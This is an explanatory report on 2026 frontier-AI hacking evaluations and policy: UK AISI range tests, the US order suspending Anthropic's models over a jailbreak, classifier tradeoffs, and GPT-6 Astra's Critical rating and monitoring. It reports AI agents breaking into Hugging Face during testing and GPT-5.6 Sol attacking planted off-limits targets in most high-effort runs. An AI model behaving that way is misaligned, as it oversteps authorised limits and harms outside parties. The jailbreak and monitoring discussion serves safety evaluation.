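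A configuration mistake in Zero Energy gave the models access to more internal systems than UK AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The results therefore show little about whether the models could have broken in from outside.

The error does not explain why the Astra models did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol if all three had the same head start. It also makes the starting point more like that of The Last Ones, where the model begins with access to the network. However, the extra access may have made the route to the goal much shorter than UK AISI planned. The institute intends to separate the two problems in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

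Other features made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up information or download tools. The simulated company also had no employees to trick and no cloud systems to break into.

### Attacks without defenders or safeguards

None of these tests included a security team trying to stop the attack. When UK AISI published its April results, its ranges also lacked defensive software, and it did not penalize models for setting off alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

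Zero Energy adds automated security controls. But no one monitored or responded to alerts, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection or keep their access once defenders reacted. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive team time to notice the intrusion. But the fastest run would fit into a single night, when many companies have no one on duty.

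Targets can also be hardened to different degrees. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but it was smaller than most corporate networks. Its results apply best to companies with good basic security and no active monitoring.

The institute switched off the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The results therefore show the danger if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model's files, not what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. To judge the risk from the public version, a developer also needs to know how often attackers get past the safeguards. UK AISI itself jailbroke GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a reason not to assume that safeguards will always hold.

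The ranges do not measure uplift either, because they test only a model working alone. A skilled penetration tester might also have compromised Zero Energy, but such testers are scarce and expensive. Anyone with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra could run many copies for a few hundred dollars each.

UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' abilities, because larger budgets and better agent software would probably improve their scores. But the results are not a floor for real attacks, which could succeed much less often than the simulated ones if they face active defenders and working safeguards.

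### How governments and companies used the results

In April, AISI advised organisations to keep to the basics, such as regular security updates, strict control over who can use which systems, and good records of activity. More urgent advice followed in December, when NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out on the same day as the Zero Energy results. It told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

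Exposing fewer systems is sensible even if results from the range overstate the danger, because it also protects against ordinary attackers. Installing every fix within hours is a harder demand, because rushed updates are risky and small organisations are short of staff.

The British government is also trying to use frontier models for its own cyber defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the NCSC, describes this work. It cites UK AISI's tests as evidence of rapid progress, but warns that simulated environments give only a limited understanding.

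OpenAI gave UK AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested from 10 to 13 November. In the model's safety document, published on 17 November, OpenAI rated the model Critical, the higher of its two danger levels. One criterion for that level is that a model can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI judged that its results supported the rating. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access.

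UK AISI published its findings two weeks after OpenAI's safety document. OpenAI could draw on the tests when it set its safeguards, but customers and outside critics could not use them to judge the release until after the model was available. So far, UK AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models, but the results do not yet show whether Anthropic's or Google's best models are equally capable.

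The institute's tests also help show how long a restriction can keep a capability from attackers. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier, The Decoder reported. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The open-weight models were further behind on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Open-weight models therefore appear to catch up on separate hacking skills sooner than on complete attacks, so the delay a restriction provides may depend on which skill it covers. AISI also cautioned that the shorter lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

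## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, which had been out for three days. Anthropic withdrew both from all customers that night. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. In the earlier cases, the companies decided who could use their models.

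### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to any customer and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, only to the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. It expected these organisations to find Mythos 5 as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better, and set the price at less than half that of Mythos Preview.

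In April, Anthropic had said it wanted to release models this capable once it could block their most dangerous answers, and it now believed it could. But only the safeguards prevented ordinary customers from using hacking skills that Anthropic had two months earlier considered too dangerous to release.

The most important safeguards were classifiers designed to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable public model, answered instead of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 made no progress on any of Anthropic's hacking tests when Anthropic did not try to evade the classifiers.

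Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would not necessarily reach dangerous material. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only harmless material inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

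Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak before the launch and did not find one. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect such attacks.

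### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the launch, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models with the strongest hacking skills. Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, would decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The order stated that this part did not authorise any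 mandatory licence or approval before release.

The deadline for the framework was 1 August, so agencies had no finished process when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic had still worked with the US government to test the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had also notified officials of the planned release several times and that they did not object.

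### The directive of 12 June

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

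Officials asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings and then felt they had "proof", a White House official said in POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The officials wanted Anthropic to take the model down while it fixed the problem.

The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the government had imposed export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). People close to Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. In both accounts, Amodei argued on the phone that the jailbreak was not serious.

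At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Violations could lead to criminal and civil penalties. Under the deemed export standard, sharing a controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

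Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, argues that officials used export controls but that "their real goal was to block use by everyone" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*).

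The legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems the public uses over the internet, where customers receive answers but never the model itself. Earlier court rulings that treated published code as protected speech might also have weakened the government's case. Anthropic complied, and the two sides settled the matter by negotiation.

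### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's concern followed partly from Anthropic's own warnings. Anthropic had said in April that a model of this kind could do great damage in the wrong hands, and it had presented the safeguards as the reason Fable 5 was safe to sell. If someone could bypass those safeguards within two days, officials had grounds to ask whether the model should stay online. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic would have avoided the order if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. The security researcher Peter Girnus had little sympathy for the company, writing that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

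Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed nothing dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

Anthropic gave a fuller and slightly less favourable account on 30 June. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. But every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

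If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no help that they couldn't have got elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but outside experts supported its conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government has not published the evidence it relied on.

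The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's position on this jailbreak, but it is less informative about whether the safeguards would have held against a determined attacker. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was arguably a better reason for concern than Amazon's report, although officials do not appear to have based the order on it.

Anthropic also objected to the order's principle of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that, if applied generally, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Every current model has narrow jailbreaks, and nobody knows how to remove them all. Herrera and Nolan found that many AI security experts agreed on this.

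But the administration did not intend to apply such a rule to every model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The rule would therefore have exempted most models in June 2026, but it would have covered more as other companies caught up. One of OpenAI's models came close to Mythos's level within two weeks.

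### Earlier distrust of Anthropic

Officials had been worried about Anthropic's models before they heard from Amazon. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, who attribute these details to The Washington Post, add that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

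The White House gave a similar account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organisation linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. News reports identified the telecoms company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the order to fears of Chinese access.

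These worries would explain why the order restricted foreigners. The jailbreak alone would not, since Americans could use it just as easily. The worries would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need to bypass cybersecurity safeguards because Anthropic had already removed them, though a simpler explanation is that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a model. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak mattered to officials too.

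Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favorable regulations. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks maintained that the earlier disputes had nothing to do with the order.

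### The cost to defenders

On 14 June, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including Moussouris and the head of the security company Sophos. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

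The signatories considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, SC Media reported. This weakens the government's case, because attackers could turn to other models. It also weakens the signatories' case, because defenders could do the same and would lose less from a shutdown.

The loss also depended on which product a defender used. Fable 5 already passed most requests about finding vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, so security teams that relied on Fable 5 mainly lost its help with ordinary programming. The members of Project Glasswing lost more, because Mythos 5 had none of the cybersecurity blocks. The best evidence of what they could do with such a model came from its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Stokel-Walker points to Mozilla's fixes in Firefox and to Cloudflare's tests of whether flaws in its own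 systems were exploitable.

A longer shutdown would have done more harm, especially to America's allies. Swire argued that the United States damages its own security if banks and power companies in allied countries can't use the best tools to check their systems. Swire also compared the controls to US limits on encryption exports in the early 1990s, when the government treated encryption products as munitions. The Clinton administration loosened many of those rules later in the decade.

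The letter called on the government to consult industry and academics on AI security, make rules through a democratic process, and enforce them openly, with "appropriate time given to remediate" any problem, as Defense One (2026) reported. A 90-minute deadline would clearly be too short to meet that standard.

On 22 June, while both models were still offline, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will change attack and defence sooner than the industry expects: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies named no model and did not call for limits on access. They told executives to install fixes faster, replace unsupported systems and disconnect anything that did not need to be on the internet.

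CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the agencies' statement to mean that models with advanced hacking skills would be publicly available within months, which is a stronger claim than the agencies made. The agencies also advised defenders to use AI because attackers were already using it. The NSA's cybersecurity director signed that advice ten days after another part of the US government had cut defenders off from two of the strongest models.

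### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order, but the first talks ended on 16 June without an agreement. On 26 June, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

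The less restricted model therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who used the models, because they could review a short list of American organisations but not hundreds of millions of customers.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If that is accurate, government testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which other officials had considered too weak to leave in place.

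The new classifier probably helped little in practice. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier would interrupt more harmless programming work. Cybersecurity Dive noted that this could make defensive research harder.

Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members, it also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover.

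With such a scale, the two sides could have used the same criteria to judge the jailbreak in June. Anthropic had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, but on this scale simplicity could make it more serious, because attackers can use a simple technique with little effort. Anthropic's stronger argument was that the jailbreak added nothing to what existing tools could do.

### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

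Stricter classifiers stop more attacks but also interrupt more honest users. How many more depends on how rare attackers are. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a model receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones:

malicious requests blocked = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

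legitimate requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

malicious share of all blocked requests = 990 ÷ (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

About ten in every 11 blocked requests are legitimate, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one, so wrongly blocking 1% of them produces about ten mistaken blocks for every malicious request. Malicious requests would have to make up one in every 100 requests to account for half of those blocked.

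Now suppose the company widens its safety margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate ones. It stops 999 malicious requests a day, nine more than before, and blocks 29,970 legitimate ones, an increase of 19,980. The company blocks 2,220 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it stops.

That tradeoff may be worthwhile if any of those nine requests could have led to an attack on a hospital, but it isn't if the attacker could have got the same answer from a free model. To judge whether a classifier is worth having, the company therefore has to know how much the blocked answers would have helped an attacker, as well as the classifier's error rates.

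Fable 5's false alarms disrupt users less than outright refusals would, because users still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Programmers and security staff, the people who fix vulnerabilities, get most of the false alarms because their routine requests, such as finding out why a program crashes, often look like attacks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

OpenAI was preparing its own new model during the dispute. On 26 June, the day the government approved Mythos 5's partial return, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would at first offer the model only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI did not name the partners, who numbered about 20. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company shared customers' names with the government, which gave its views.

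OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. This result put the model near the threshold the administration had described two weeks earlier. OpenAI judged the model below the company's Critical danger level. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit without help.

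OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wider release, but did not want such government control to become the "long-term default". It argued that the process, in which the government helped decide who got access, kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners who needed them. OpenAI had made much the same case for Trusted Access for Cyber in April, when it objected to companies deciding centrally who could defend themselves.

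CAISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them, according to Quartz (2026). Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing whether the government, which was vetting its models, might take a stake in the company.

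A White House official denied that the administration had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official's account was consistent with the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to agree to a voluntary request.

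| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | Glasswing members | Not yet announced |
| 12 June, late evening | No customers | No customers | Not yet announced |
| 26 June | No customers | Some US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | Any customer | Some US organisations | A small approved group |
| 9 July | Any customer | Some US organisations | Any customer |

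Ball described the result as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics also worry that a company the government treats unfairly has no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal. One advantage of the informal approach was speed. The government dropped its limits on GPT-5.6 Sol within two weeks, and a formal licensing system might have taken longer.

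### Version 5.2 and the bills in Congress

Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two again share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, as Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anthropic had at first chosen its partners itself, so accepting applications brought it closer to OpenAI's approach.

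Congress has not yet given the government clear power to approve or block models. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none has become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative who is sponsoring one of them, complained in June that there was "No law. No process. No oversight" while the administration decided "company by company" who got access.

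Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

On the night of the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have required the government to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety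 backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

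## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's first Critical rating

In June 2026, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request. In August, it chose to delay its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, because tests suggested that Astra might be the first model to reach Critical, the company's higher danger level. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, with its most advanced hacking functions restricted.

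### How Critical differs from High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days in many important, hardened systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra protections that make them difficult to attack.

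| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Automates this for flaws that matter in real operations | Builds zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems |
| Complete attacks | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| When OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse | Before release | During development as well |

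A model rated High lets attackers do more of what they already do, while one rated Critical creates a threat with no clear precedent. OpenAI wants to prevent the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The definitions don't specify how many systems count as "many", or how a hardened target differs from a reasonably hardened one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It also warns that AI might help human attackers enormously before it automates their work, a danger that a threshold based on automation could miss.

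The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions.

### From the first warning to the release

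In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI first warned the public about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after several days of tests, it had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every agent running on Astra, including during training, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity.

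OpenAI paused only some of the work, although the framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. If the new requirements counted as that specification, work that met them could continue. But OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged which work met them. The August post lists the new controls but gives no standard that an outsider could check them against.

OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer than other work, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its 1 September post confirming the Critical rating. It restarted the main run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced the rating.

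The rating explains only part of the delay. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the release was delayed by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face". The company then took extra time to make the launch safe. In its written account, OpenAI describes a narrower pause of only "certain frontier training".

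### Astra's benchmark scores

OpenAI no longer used the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, two of the tests behind GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating, because newer models scored too close to the maximum. It relied instead on harder benchmarks and on attacks against real products.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model makes five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt gets the engine to run the attacker's code, the model earns full marks for that flaw. Otherwise it earns partial credit for the steps it completed.

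A perfect score therefore does not mean that every attempt worked. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of full marks on all 41 flaws is:

[1 − (1 − p)⁵]⁴¹

If p is 0.56, this comes to about one half, so a model that fails nearly half its attempts could still score 100%. Astra's real success rate was probably higher, because it scored 100% even at the lowest setting.

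OpenAI's more serious doubt about the result was contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen public information about the flaws in training, since they were old enough. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, then recalled a different known flaw and used that one to take control.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 high-severity flaws in the same engine, disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, a series of exploits that work together. The task required only known flaws, so these discoveries are good evidence that Astra could find new ones without being told to look for them, although both came from a single piece of software.

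Astra did less well on ExploitGym, scoring 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitGym covers Chrome's engine, Linux and many other programs, and gives no credit for partial progress. It also requires the model to use the intended flaw, so Astra's use of the remembered flaw would not have counted.

Two other tests depended less on public information. In one, the model had to figure out how privately developed programs worked without seeing their source code. Given four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The other test used 22 software components similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke through 10 of the components, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one.

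### Attacks on a real browser and operating system

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system, neither of which it named. It gave Astra a goal, the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task. Experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

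Astra took 29 hours to develop its first browser exploit. When the browser opened a malicious page, the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

In less than 12 hours, Astra found several zero-days in the operating system and used one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

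The browser result was a clear advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not completed a browser exploit without help in OpenAI's earlier tests. It is also stronger evidence of Astra's abilities than a perfect score on ExploitBench, which doesn't require a sandbox escape.

Still, the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and two products are few. The operating system attack required an account on the machine, and the experts had to notice the missing browser protections and send Astra back to work. OpenAI based its rating on all the tests together. Its evidence that Astra could carry out new kinds of complete attack was more limited, and the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results did not provide more direct support until December.

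### Do Irregular's results contradict OpenAI's?

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of challenges in which a model must attack real software or hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its discoveries included a zero-day in a widely used database system that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

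But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra was also barely better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%.

The Elite result is weaker evidence of a limit than it may seem. Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, and Astra solved more of the Hard ones (39%) than the Medium ones (30%), so the labels were an imperfect guide to what the model found difficult. Seven challenges are also very few. A model with a 30% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 8% of the time:

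0.70⁷ ≈ 0.08

OpenAI's finding that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system seems to conflict with Irregular's finding, probably in large part because the two used "hardened" differently. OpenAI used it for a browser with the protections of the normal public release. Irregular did not define "fully hardened", but seems to have meant a stricter standard.

A later OpenAI model supports this reading. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research, and rated it Critical too. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. OpenAI must therefore consider a model Critical even if it can't get past the best-defended targets.

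The test conditions also differed. Irregular gave Astra no access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI let it use the web. But Irregular made the test easier in one respect by switching off the browser's content sandbox, so the browser exploit Astra built there could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself.

The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI has good evidence that Astra can defeat the normal protections of some widely used products, but the published tests do not show that it could break into the best-defended banks or power companies. OpenAI still had good reason to apply the stricter rules, because underestimating the model could have done far more harm than overestimating it.

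### What the 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI prepared for misuse by attackers and unauthorised attacks by Astra. The worst outcomes it considered were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the financial system causing billions of dollars in losses.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to jailbreak a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably exaggerates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI used other AI models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist such attacks. Half of the test prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, to check that the training worked on unfamiliar prompts.

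Forlini pointed out that Astra complied with the remaining 8.5% of prompts, or about one in 12. That rate doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed, because the prompts were unusually difficult and OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that check its answers in normal use.

But an attacker can keep trying, as in the simulated network attacks. With ten jailbreaks that each have an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one works is:

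1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The true figure could be much lower because similar jailbreaks often fail together. Even so, refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, so OpenAI also needs its classifiers to block the answer or its account monitoring to detect the failed attempts.

Some of these classifiers examine the model's internal activity while it writes. If they find a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer until another check determines whether it is harmful. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, a slower model also reviews what the fast classifiers flag. In OpenAI's offline tests, that slower model performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, so this layer had not clearly improved as the models became better at hacking.

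OpenAI also asked four outside companies to look for jailbreaks. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which considered both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how capable the model remained. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The search had an advantage over real attackers because it had access to the model's private reasoning and the rules behind the safeguards.

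### Monitoring Astra's own actions

To catch unauthorised attacks by the model itself, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra. The monitor checks the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The monitor can pause or end the task if it detects a serious problem.

In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted easier targets that the models were not supposed to attack. With the production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never attacked them. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not show that Astra would respect limits in other situations.

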